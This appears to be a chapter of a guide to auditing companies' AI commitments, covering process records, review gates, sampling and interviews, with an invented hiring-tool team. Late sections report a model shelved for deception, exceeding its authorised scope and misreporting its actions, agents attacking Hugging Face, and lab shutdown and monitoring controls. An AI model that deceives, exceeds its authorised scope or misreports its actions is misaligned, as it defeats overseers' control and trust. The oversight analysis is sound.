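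Wu objects that auditors who begin with preset values may overlook whatever does not fit them, including new risks. In the invented example, the tool might misread CVs with unusual layouts, which some disabled applicants might use because of their writing software. The team committed to comparing men with women and younger people with older ones, so it could keep that commitment in full for years while rejecting these applicants.

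Adding disability to the list would fix this case but would not help the team discover the next one. A better reply is a separate commitment to search for harms that no other commitment covers. The handbook rule that two outside recruiters score 50 rejected applications every three months could serve this purpose if somebody followed it. The recruiters would also write down any rejection that seemed wrong for a reason the team had not considered, and the head of product would have to answer within 30 days. An auditor can check whether the search took place and what the team did about the findings.

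Auditors can also allow for unexpected findings in their own work. AstraZeneca's auditors asked open-ended questions instead of using a yes-or-no checklist, and one of them told Mökander and Floridi that the rich information came from "listening to the answers and asking relevant follow-up questions".

These replies only partly answer the objection. Even a thorough search for unknown harms can miss one, and 50 applications a quarter is a small sample. The kind of observer Wu proposes would cost more, but would not depend on anyone having written the right statement beforehand.

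### Satisfying the wording

People also learn to meet a target without serving its purpose. Mökander and Floridi cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and note that checklists can reduce an audit to ticking boxes.

This could happen with the invented team's commitment. If the team made the tool worse at recognising qualified men, so that it shortlisted 72% of them instead of 90%, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 2. The release would pass, but no woman would be better off and 18 in every 100 qualified men would lose their place on the shortlist. The team could also exempt small releases from the commitment by calling them "patches".

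More careful drafting closes the loopholes that somebody has thought of. The team could add that the share of qualified applicants who are shortlisted must not fall for any group from one release to the next, and define a release as any change to the model that customers use. But a determined team will find another loophole, and each addition makes the commitment longer and harder to follow.

An auditor can therefore calculate a few measures that the commitment doesn't mention and the team didn't know about in advance. A bad result on one of these would show that the commitment protects applicants less well than it appears to, though it wouldn't prove that the team broke its word. The auditor can also learn from the team's response, since a team that cares about applicants will usually want to change the commitment, while one that cares mainly about passing the audit will point out that it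 complied.

The objection is strong, but it isn't a reason to return to vague statements. "We take appropriate action" already permits almost anything, so a company can satisfy it without having to game it.

### Fixing the version and the date

The auditor and the company should agree on the exact text of each commitment, and save a dated copy, before the auditor asks for any results. Otherwise either side can change the wording to fit the records. The company that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues describe was still defining its principles during the assessment. This did little harm because the aim was to learn and advise, but it would have undermined a finding that the company had kept its commitments.

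Companies also change their commitments, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes to weaken them for bad ones, so an auditor needs the full history. Suppose the invented team adopts the new commitment in January and raises the threshold from 5 points to 8 on 1 June. A version released in April with a gap of 7 points and no written exception broke the commitment, although it would look acceptable to someone who read only the current text. The auditor should judge each release by the wording in force on its release date. The auditor should also record the June change as a separate entry in the findings, with the name of the person who approved it and the test results that person had already seen.

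The same rule protects the team. Last year the team tested only the ratio of shortlisting rates, and the version with the 20-point gap between qualified men and women passed. An auditor can report that this version would fail the new commitment by 15 points, but cannot fairly say that the team broke the commitment, because the team had not yet made it.

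## Collecting process records and testing them

Once the auditor and the company have agreed on the wording of a commitment, the auditor can ask for process records, which are documents or logs that show who made a decision, how, when and why. The invented team's build log may show that the fairness test ran on a Wednesday and found a gap, while a process record might show that four people met on Thursday, that one wanted to delay the release, and why the others disagreed.

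The auditor should first ask the team to stop deleting records. Many companies let chat messages and logs expire after a few weeks, so an auditor who spends a month drafting questions may lose the records needed to answer them.

### Records worth asking for

| Record | What it could show about the invented team | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment: a study of whom a system could harm, and how | Whether the team thought about rejected applicants before it built the tool | Whether it came before the main design choices and changed any of them |
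| Model documentation: a description of a model's purpose, data, test results and limits | What the team knew about weak results for particular groups | Whether it describes the version that customers use |
| Decision log: a running list of choices and reasons | Why the team compares shortlisting rates | Whether it includes the options the team rejected |
| Minutes | Who attended a release review and who objected | Whether people did what they agreed to do |
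| Risk register: a list of possible problems, each with a rating and an owner | Which harms the team expected | Whether the ratings ever change |
| Incident file: an account of something that went wrong and the response | How the team treated applicants after a mistake | Whether customers complained about anything that is not in it |
| Exception: written permission to depart from a commitment | What the team put ahead of fairness, and who allowed it | Whether it had an end date, and whether people kept renewing it |

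Exception records and incident files are good places to start, because they cover occasions when the commitment was hard to keep or somebody broke it. A team with no recorded exceptions may simply not write them down, so it can look better than a team with five well-explained ones. An auditor who counts every recorded exception against a team will teach people to stop recording them.

A team of 12 may have no document called a decision log, so asking where people wrote things down works better than asking for a form by name. If the team once argued by email about marking down applicants with gaps in their employment history, that thread is more useful than an empty spreadsheet titled "decision log", and it may be the only record that they considered the idea.

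### Internal audit methods for AI

Internal auditors check a company's own work and report to its board, so that the managers they are checking cannot easily bury the findings. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, adapted the idea to AI products. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. Their method takes place before launch and has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for, which principles it should meet and whom it might harm.
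2. Mapping: they find out who is building it, interview them and review the existing documents.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the development process should have produced.
4. Testing: they try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a report.

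At the third stage, the auditors use a checklist of every document they expect, and they cannot begin the review until the set is complete. With the checklist, they can record a missing document as a finding, whereas an auditor who reads only what the team hands over might never notice that it is missing.

Raji and colleagues let auditors fill in missing documents afterwards, either by writing them or by making the team do it. This is sensible if the aim is a safer product, because a risk has to be described before anyone can review it. But a document written later is poor evidence of how the team made its decisions at the time. An auditor who wants to know that should mark the document with the date it was written and still count the original as missing.

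The documents go into a "design history file", which should allow someone to reconstruct the key decisions later. Raji and colleagues borrowed the idea from the medical device industry, where American law requires manufacturers to keep such a file. They illustrate the method with two hypothetical products, a smile detector for photo booths and a tool for screening reports of child abuse, so the paper contains no results from a real audit. They also concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit.

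*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) moves from auditing one product to auditing a whole company repeatedly. It covers companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models and focuses on catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Most of its method would work just as well for fairness.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. A model-level audit covers how the model behaves and whether the company's tests of it are sound. A system-level audit covers what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit covers who makes decisions, what information they have and whether they can stop a release. For the invented team, an auditor would rerun the fairness test at the model level, check at the system level that the build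 system blocks any release that lacks a results file, and find out at the governance level whether the managing director reads the exceptions before signing them.

Governance-level audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay current longest because committees change more slowly than models. But they can miss what is happening at lower levels. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but still failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then used.

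The paper also sorts the information an auditor might see into four kinds, which it takes from earlier work on outside reviews:

| Kind of information | Examples | What auditors can judge with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Policies, organisation charts, board minutes | What the company intends, and who is responsible |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation | The design of a control |
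| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | The operation of a control |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | How the model and the automatic controls behave |

If a company withholds evidence an auditor needs, Gomez and colleagues recommend that the auditor give only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than the usual "reasonable assurance", and explain how the missing evidence affected that conclusion. The categories are a little loose. For example, board minutes count as structural, although good minutes also show what people did.

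### Cases where the rules changed a decision

Gomez and colleagues pair each type of evidence with an example of a control test. Auditors might search board minutes for a model that the company deployed despite unresolved safety concerns, or compare actual decisions with the company's own limits. They might check that signs of unfairness in early tests led to action before deployment. The most useful test for an auditor interested in values is to look for documented cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision.

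This test is hard because the auditor has to show that the rule caused the change. Suppose the invented team planned release 23 for 12 May but published it on 20 May, and the head of product offers the delay as proof that the fairness rule works. The minutes of 11 May mention a gap for older applicants. But the bug tracker shows that customers could not log in until an engineer fixed the fault on 19 May, so the release would have been late anyway. The delay would be much better evidence if the engineer had fixed the login fault on 11 May and the team had spent the next week retraining the model.

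The auditor needs the plan from before the problem came up, as well as the record of what happened afterwards. Altered decisions are also less well recorded than halted ones. For example, the team might have turned down a customer who wanted to reject all applications below a cut-off without reading them, and the only record may be two lines in a salesperson's email.

If a search finds no cases of a review delaying a release, the team may have repaired every gap beforehand, or nobody may have dared to hold anything up. The first explanation is ruled out if the test logs contain large gaps and the releases went ahead unchanged.

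Gomez and colleagues offer their tests as illustrations and did not try them in a company. They also warn that frequent audits take staff away from safety work, which is a good reason to run this test before asking for many other documents.

### From release to record, and back again

An auditor should trace the invented team's records in both directions. To find releases that skipped the review, the auditor starts with the list of 40 releases that customers received and looks for a review record for each.

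When starting from the records, the auditor looks for the release that each review concerns. This reveals other problems, such as a review of a model whose hash does not match the one customers received, or an approval "on condition that we fix the age gap" with no later change to the model. A review may also have no release at all. This could be a clerical mistake, or the team may have decided not to publish that version, which is the kind of case the auditor hopes to find.

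Suppose 8 of the 40 releases have no review record. An auditor who started only from the 32 records would match each one to a release and report a perfect score.

Auditors often check a sample instead of everything. If this auditor picks 10 of the 40 releases at random, the chance that the first has a record is 32/40. If it does, the chance for the next is 31/39, and so on down to 23/31 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.076, so the sample misses all 8 gaps about 8% of the time. The chance rises quickly when fewer records are missing:

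| Releases without a record, out of 40 | Chance that a random 10 misses them all | Chance that a random 20 misses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 56% | 24% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |

Finding no skipped reviews in a sample of 10 is decent evidence that the team doesn't skip them routinely, but the sample could easily have missed one or two. Those may be the ones that mattered, because people are most tempted to skip a review when they expect bad news.

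With only 40 releases, the auditor should check that a record exists for every one, which takes an afternoon, and sample only when reading records closely, which is slower. The auditor should closely read every record for a release that had a large gap, came out late or needed an exception, and add a few at random from the rest so that the team can't predict which will be read. The percentages in the table assume a random sample, so they don't apply if the head of product chooses the ten releases.

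### Records made at the time

A person who writes a note on the day of a decision doesn't yet know whether applicants will complain or what an auditor will ask. Someone who writes one a year later knows both, has forgotten some of the details and may have a job to protect. The later note often contains less that anyone could check. For example, a note from the day might read "6-point gap for over-40s, sales says customer will walk, releasing, recheck Monday", while a version written for the auditor might read "The team carefully considered fairness and concluded that release was appropriate".

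The date typed at the top of a document is very weak evidence of when it was written. A file's timestamp is somewhat better, but copying the file can change it, and an employee can alter it deliberately. The best dates come from systems the team does not control, such as a customer's inbox or the email provider's server.

Most online editors also keep a history of changes. If it shows that all 40 of the invented team's review forms were created on one afternoon in the week before the audit, the auditor should ask why. Moving old files to new software can innocently produce the same record, but in that case the team should be able to produce some of the old files.

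A document's contents can also reveal that it was fabricated. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Corporate Takeover Attempt Based on Fabricated Documents* describes a dispute over who owned a company called Tracki, in which one man relied on a written consent dated 2019. A forensic expert found that someone had made it from a consent drafted in 2020, and that the two were identical except for the passages giving the man power, which were in a different font. The court concluded that the 2019 consent was fabricated. Even without a laboratory, an auditor can look for similar inconsistencies, such as a form dated March that lists a colleague who joined in July.

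Traces of disagreement are another good sign, because when people really discuss a release, somebody usually asks an awkward question or corrects a figure. Forty sets of minutes that all record agreement in the same words suggest that there was little discussion, though a two-line record can be accurate if the release was easy.

A record written the same day can still be false, because people can write a misleading record as easily as they can mislead an auditor. Lateness isn't necessarily a sign of dishonesty, since the writer may have been ill or busy. A late note headed "written in October from memory" deserves more trust than one with a false date.

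### Meta's rules for its chatbots

An internal document can reveal the standard a company has actually approved, as a leak from Meta shows. According to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, an August 2025 Reuters story carried by Global News, the document was called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" and ran to more than 200 pages. It set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's products, and it permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved these standards.

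Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualises children. An auditor who had read only those policies would have concluded that Meta prohibited what the document allowed.

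A mistake is possible in a document of that length. But if the list of approvals is accurate, either several departments accepted the passages or they approved the document without noticing them. A board should want to know which, and the edit history and reviewers' comments could probably show it. Outsiders could not check the correction because Meta declined to provide the updated document.

The rulebook shows what Meta allowed its chatbots to do, but not how often they did it. It included a warning that the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. Still, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called documents like this some of the best documentation of how such systems can be expected to behave, and wished that AI companies published more of them.

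In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (2025), US senator Josh Hawley told Meta to preserve its records immediately so that Congress could investigate. Some earlier records became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), also a Reuters story, quotes several of them. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected in writing to letting adults create romantic chatbots that posed as minors. According to a summary of a meeting that February, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed". In March, an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls", but that the managers of the AI products had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision.

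These are the records of disagreement that an auditor hopes to find, and they date from more than a year before the scandal. But the state's lawyers chose which documents to file, and Stone accused them of "cherry-picking". He pointed out that the same documents show Zuckerberg saying that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. None of the documents cited in the filing came from Zuckerberg, so they are other people's accounts of what he wanted. An auditor inside the company could ask for the complete threads and for the draft that the meeting thought too restrictive.

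### What outside readers could do with the documents

Most outsiders see only the documentation that companies choose to publish. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova, in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), interviewed 19 people who might use such documentation to hold companies to account, 6 in law or regulation and 13 in civil society. During an hour-long interview, each person read a real example, such as a model card, which summarises how a model performs and what it is for.

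The readers thought such documents valuable in principle but had trouble using them to protect anyone. The documents covered data and accuracy at length but gave much less detail about how people would use the model, which is where the harm happens. One reader looked at Meta's public description of how Instagram chooses posts and noticed that it gave only some of the rules. The reader said the full list would make it possible to work out which rule might harm which group. The leaked chatbot rulebook was much closer to a full list of rules.

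Several readers suspected that companies publish documents for their best models but not for the doubtful ones. They said they could be more useful if they saw process records of unfinished models, because they could point out problems before launch. They also wanted these records to show who had framed the problem, which incentives the developers had and which policy choices lay behind apparently technical decisions.

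They recognised why companies hold back. One said that legal departments worry about liability if a company admits it knew about a harm. The same worry can stop employees from writing things down, so an auditor who finds suspiciously few records should ask what the lawyers advised.

Kawakami and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. They worked for Microsoft at the time, and some people they contacted refused to take part in research funded by a technology company, so the sample may lean towards friendlier critics. Most participants were in the United States. The study recorded what readers believed they could do, but did not test whether better documents would have helped them catch a harmful system.

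### Paperwork for its own sake

One of the readers complained that companies were rushing out powerful systems with thin documentation that got "the boxes checked". This is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's account, in which outsiders reward the appearance of care. Demanding more documents can make the problem worse, because people who already find documentation a chore will look for the quickest way to produce it, and vendors will sell them one.

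A dispute about Delve, a company that sells software for obtaining security certificates, shows what this might look like. In *Delve*, an anonymous customer, Deepdelver (2026), alleged that the software came with board minutes for meetings that never happened, ten standard risks and three ready-made security incidents, all of which a customer could accept with a few clicks. Deepdelver also alleged that a public page listing a customer's security measures was complete before the customer had done any work. Sherry, in *The Delve Scandal*, reported for the business magazine *Inc.* that technology firms were distancing themselves from the company. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denies producing fake evidence and says the minutes and forms are only starting points, which customers are responsible for correcting and completing.

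An auditor can learn from the case without deciding who is right. Templates are normal and often helpful, so the auditor should look at what the company changed. If the invented team's risk register contains the same ten risks as the template and none of them mentions job applicants, the team probably didn't think about its own tool.

Deepdelver claimed that Delve's product contained hardly any AI and consisted mostly of templates. Templates produce repeated wording that can reveal fabricated records, but a current language model can avoid that repetition. It can write 40 different sets of minutes in a morning, each with a plausible objection and a few spelling mistakes. Fluent prose was never good evidence that a meeting took place, and a recorded disagreement no longer is either, unless something outside the minutes supports it.

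So the auditor has to rely more on checking a record against other sources. If the minutes mention a gap of 6 points, the test log from that day should contain the same figure. If they mention an angry customer, the customer should have the emails. Someone with access to the team's files could feed true details to a model and produce a convincing forgery, so it is worth the effort to get copies held by customers or in logs that the team cannot alter undetected.

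A record written with a language model can still be useful evidence. Many teams use one to summarise their meetings, and the summary may be more complete than a tired engineer's notes. It may also play down an objection, so the auditor should ask for the recording or transcript while it still exists.

The best test of any such document is whether anyone used it. Suppose a model drafted the invented team's impact assessment, and an engineer then crossed out half of it, added the problem of CVs with unusual layouts and changed the tool the following week. That assessment was useful, unlike a beautifully written one that nobody has opened since it was saved.

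## Testing whether a review gate can stop a release

A review gate is a point that a project may not pass until a named person or body has approved it. Records may show that reviewers met before every release, but the meetings protect applicants only if the reviewers could have stopped a release by refusing approval.

### The parts of a gate

A gate needs a trigger, which is the rule for what must go through it. It also needs reviewers, criteria for them to apply, enough authority to enforce a refusal, and a procedure for overrides.

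In the invented example, every new version of the shortlisting tool triggers a review. Two engineers and a company lawyer read the test results, decide whether the version treats applicants fairly, and record their decision. The managing director can override a refusal in writing. The gate looks decent as written, but "fairly" is vague, so a reviewer who wants to refuse a version may struggle to justify the refusal.

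Some changes may never reach the reviewers. For example, a customer might ask the team to switch on automatic rejection for every applicant below a cut-off. That would affect applicants more than most new versions do, but the team calls it a settings change, which counts as low risk and needs no review. To check for this, an auditor can reclassify a random sample of the changes that skipped the gate, without seeing the team's labels.

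The review may also come too late to stop a release. If the head of product has promised customers a new version on Friday, reviewers who meet on Thursday can block it only by breaking that promise. They will be tempted to ask for something small that the team can fix overnight. The auditor can compare the date of each review with the date the company first told customers about the release.

Both engineers on the panel report to the head of product, who influences their pay. Even honest reviewers may find it hard to refuse their manager's release three times in a row. It helps to ask who writes the reviewers' appraisals and who can remove them from the panel.

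An override is easiest to hide when nobody requests it. For example, an engineer with administrator rights might publish a version on Wednesday evening, and the panel might approve it on Thursday. An auditor who has matched every release to a review record should also compare the times, because an approval dated after the release means the release went ahead without approval.

The auditor can also test the gate by asking an engineer to publish a dummy version without approval, in a copy of the system that no customer uses. If the engineer succeeds, the gate depends entirely on people choosing to wait for approval. The auditor should then get a list of everyone whose account can publish a release.

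### Who decides what needs review

Microsoft has a central review for what it calls sensitive uses of AI. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a project triggers this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
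- restrict or undermine people's human rights

A tool that shortlists job applicants would presumably meet the criterion about life opportunities.

The sensitive-uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Nearly 30% of the recent cases were systems built for particular customers. The staff who build them have a commercial reason to avoid a review, so it is mildly encouraging that they submit any, though the figures can't show how many they should have submitted.

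The totals count only cases, so they can't be used to calculate how often reviewers refused a project or made a team change it. Some cases seem to end in refusal. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* mentions Microsoft's claim that it had declined to build and deploy specific applications. In a filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk in an advanced model that it cannot sufficiently reduce. An auditor would learn more from how many cases were refused, changed or withdrawn than from the total.

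Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same 12 months, or about ten every working day. Employees answer a few factual questions about their project, and software then directs them to the relevant requirements. The company says it has added quality checks to this process, which it needs because the initial view of a project's risk depends on answers from people who want to release it.

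Meta planned to rely on such answers much more heavily. For years, human reviewers had assessed almost every new feature of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, children and public debate, and a feature needed their approval before it could reach billions of users. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that, according to internal documents obtained by NPR, the American public broadcaster, software would soon handle up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and what to do about them. The same team would then confirm that it had done those things. People would still review some projects, including ones with new kinds of risk, but the product team would decide which ones.

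Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. It also has a reasonable case for automation, because a reviewer who doesn't have to read about hundreds of trivial changes can spend longer on a dangerous one. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, said that people can only do so much in a given time, though she wanted humans to check the systems.

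But the documents also showed that Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety and risks to young people. Some changes in those areas are surely trivial, so this does not directly contradict Meta's reply. The audits could settle the matter if human reviewers reassessed a random sample of automated approvals without seeing the software's decision, and Meta published how often the reviewers disagreed with it.

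### Disputes over OpenAI's safety board

A review gate with a clear trigger can still fail if people rely on hearsay about what it decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft had also run a test of the model in India that the committee had not approved, and Altman did not mention this to the directors.

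If this account is right, the directors should have been getting decisions straight from the committee. The test in India points to a different weakness, which is that people can easily persuade themselves a trial in one country isn't really a release. A trigger should therefore explicitly cover trials, including those a partner runs.

Another dispute came out in court in May 2026, in a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman by Elon Musk, an early investor in the company. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in sworn video testimony that Altman had incorrectly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. A copy of a news report on techyes.pages.dev (2026) adds that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. According to AI Directory, Kwon's account did not match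 Altman's, and Murati sent the model through the board anyway.

According to Murati, Altman said the lawyers had found a review unnecessary. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit as a whole by saying that Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati now runs another AI company too. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field (2026) judged that the records she produced "mostly confuse her own story", but that article is about Altman's brief removal in 2023, not specifically the safety board.

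None of this shows what the lawyers told Altman, and an honest misunderstanding would also fit Murati's testimony. By her account, the review gate worked that time because one executive checked. Requiring written exemptions would probably have prevented the dispute, because if no model could skip the board without a dated note from the lawyer who made that decision, Murati could have asked for the note.

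OpenAI has since published rules on who decides. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders recommends safeguards for the company's most advanced models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The advisers therefore cannot stop a release on their own. An auditor would want to know how often the leadership rejected their advice, and whether the directors learned of the rejections from the advisers or from the leadership.

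OpenAI also says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after it confirms that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Announcing these conditions in advance is better than improvising an exception just before a launch, but it makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on its least careful competitor.

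### No refusals in 40 releases

Last year the invented team's review gate blocked none of the 40 releases and sent 2 back for changes. A sceptical board member might take this as proof that the gate approves releases without real scrutiny, while the head of product might say that the team does good work.

If the gate has the same chance, r, of refusing each release, the chance that it refuses none of 40 is (1 − r)^40. That equals 5% when r is about 0.072, so the 95% upper bound on the refusal rate is about 7%. If the true rate were any higher, a year with no refusals would be less than 5% likely. Dividing 3 by the number of releases gives a quick approximation of the bound, which is 7.5% here. A gate that refuses one release in 20 would still refuse none of 40 about 13% of the time.

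The auditor can therefore rule out a gate that refuses releases often, but a good gate refuses only bad releases, so the auditor needs to know how often this one refuses those. If only 3 of the 40 versions had a serious fairness problem when they reached the reviewers, only those 3 tested the gate, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 63% on how often it refuses bad releases. If none of the 40 did, the year's results provide no evidence about how the gate would handle such a problem.

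The record is only weak evidence for the board member's view. A rubber stamp would certainly approve all 40 releases. But if a careful team let a serious problem reach the reviewers once in every 100 releases, and the reviewers always caught it, they would still have a year without refusals 67% of the time. The observed record is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with a rubber stamp as with these reviewers.

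Of the two releases that the reviewers sent back, perhaps one needed a clearer note to customers and the other was missing results for applicants over 40, which the reviewers asked for, delaying the release by four days. The second case would show that somebody read the file and that the team accepted a delay, but not that the reviewers would have held out against a determined head of product.

### Looking behind the approvals

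The build log includes fairness tests on versions that the reviewers never saw. Suppose it shows that 9 of the 40 versions first had a large gap between groups, and that engineers retrained the model and closed the gap in 8 of them before the review. The head of product's explanation would then seem much more credible. The auditor should check that the engineers changed the model rather than rerunning the test on new samples until it passed. The ninth version would be even more useful to the auditor, because the reviewers approved it with the gap still there.

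Early repairs may reflect only the engineers' own diligence, and the gate might still approve everything it receives. If so, applicants would lose their protection when those engineers left. But the gate may also be the reason for the repairs. A message such as "fix the age gap before Thursday or they'll bounce it" would suggest that the reviewers influence the team without having to refuse anything.

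Approval times give some evidence of how carefully the reviewers work. If they approved 31 of the 40 versions within ten minutes of receiving the files, they can't have read much. Ten minutes may be plenty for a corrected spelling mistake, so the auditor should compare approval times for small and large changes. Reviewers who spend the same ten minutes on a retrained model are probably not examining it.

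The most direct test is to plant a fault, much as airports send a fake weapon through a scanner to see whether the staff notice. With the managing director's agreement, the auditor prepares a version of the invented tool that shortlists far fewer qualified applicants over 40, and submits it with accurate test results in the usual format. The reviewers don't know it is a test. The build system must permanently block that file so that no customer receives it, even if the reviewers approve it.

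Planting a handful of faults can expose a bad review gate, but it isn't enough to prove that a gate works. If the reviewers miss an obvious 20-point gap, the auditor has learned something important from one case. If they catch all five planted faults, the 95% lower bound on their catch rate is still only 55%. Catching ten out of ten would raise it to 74%, but by then the reviewers would probably have realized they were being tested.

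Planted faults can also damage trust, and people who feel tricked may be less candid in an interview the following week. The managing director can reduce the damage by telling the reviewers at the start of the year that some submissions will be tests. A gentler alternative is to give last year's files to an outside reviewer who doesn't know what the panel decided. If the outsider would have refused six of the 40, the auditor can ask the panel about those six. This avoids deception, but the outsider will find it easier to say no than the panel did, because no manager is waiting for an answer.

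### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and, without checking back, went beyond what people had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and one about reporting its own actions. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traces the decision to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised.

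This is far better evidence than 40 approvals. OpenAI had set a launch date, and ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex were due to use the model within weeks. OpenAI stopped anyway, which shows that somebody at the company was able and willing to halt a major release at a late stage. If its safety reviews existed only for show, it would have been easier to approve the model or quietly lower its standards.

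It is harder to say how much OpenAI lost by refusing the release. The delay was short, since OpenAI announced a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to refuse, as well as an ethical one, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a bad product. A programmer whose assistant deletes the wrong files and then hides it will soon look for another assistant. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that harms other people. For example, the invented team's tool could please recruiters while rejecting qualified applicants.

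Outside pressure may also explain why a company refuses a release. TechSpot reports that OpenAI announced a slower pace of development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and other organisations. The announcement came just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that did not slow down. A company under such pressure might refuse a release that it would otherwise have allowed.

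In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed safety standards for all leading developers. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their argument, including the statement that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage. That may well be true, but a company asking for rules that bind its rivals has a reason to emphasise what it gave up.

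An auditor inside OpenAI would want to know when the company set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. If it fixed a pass mark before the tests, the refusal to release the model shows that the company followed a rule. If the leaders decided only after seeing the results that they were too bad, the refusal is evidence of their judgement that month, and different leaders might decide differently. Because Jain compared the model with the previous one, the auditor would also want to know whether the rule was only that a new model must not be worse than the last. Such a rule would permit any level of deception that the last model had already reached.

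Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Better evidence about the gate cannot resolve that objection, because even a gate that works perfectly applies the company's own standard.

The refusal also concerned only public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides the company's safeguards into three stages (research, internal use and release to customers) and says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models in the research stage train without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also order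 a research model to stop, and its output ends within 35 seconds.

These controls matter because a model never released to customers can still do damage from inside the company. OpenAI's account is evidence of how the controls are designed, but to judge how they work in practice, an auditor would need the log of automatic stops, including what triggered each one, how long the work stayed stopped, and who allowed it to restart.

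## Interviewing, surveying and watching the people who do the work

The invented team's records may show that reviewers approved a version with a large gap between groups, but not why nobody delayed it. The people who were there may know, but they may also have forgotten, want to protect a colleague, or sincerely believe that they follow a rule they often ignore. An auditor gets useful evidence by asking them about particular decisions and then checking the answers, but very little by asking whether they value fairness.

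### Choosing whom to interview

The auditor should choose interviewees from a full staff list, because if the head of product picks them, the auditor will probably meet the most articulate and least annoyed members of the team. The invented team has only 12 people, so the auditor can interview each of them for an hour in two or three days. Some useful witnesses are not on the team's list, such as the salesperson who promises release dates, the support worker who reads complaints and the engineer who left in the spring. In a company of thousands, the auditor can draw names at random within each rank and department.

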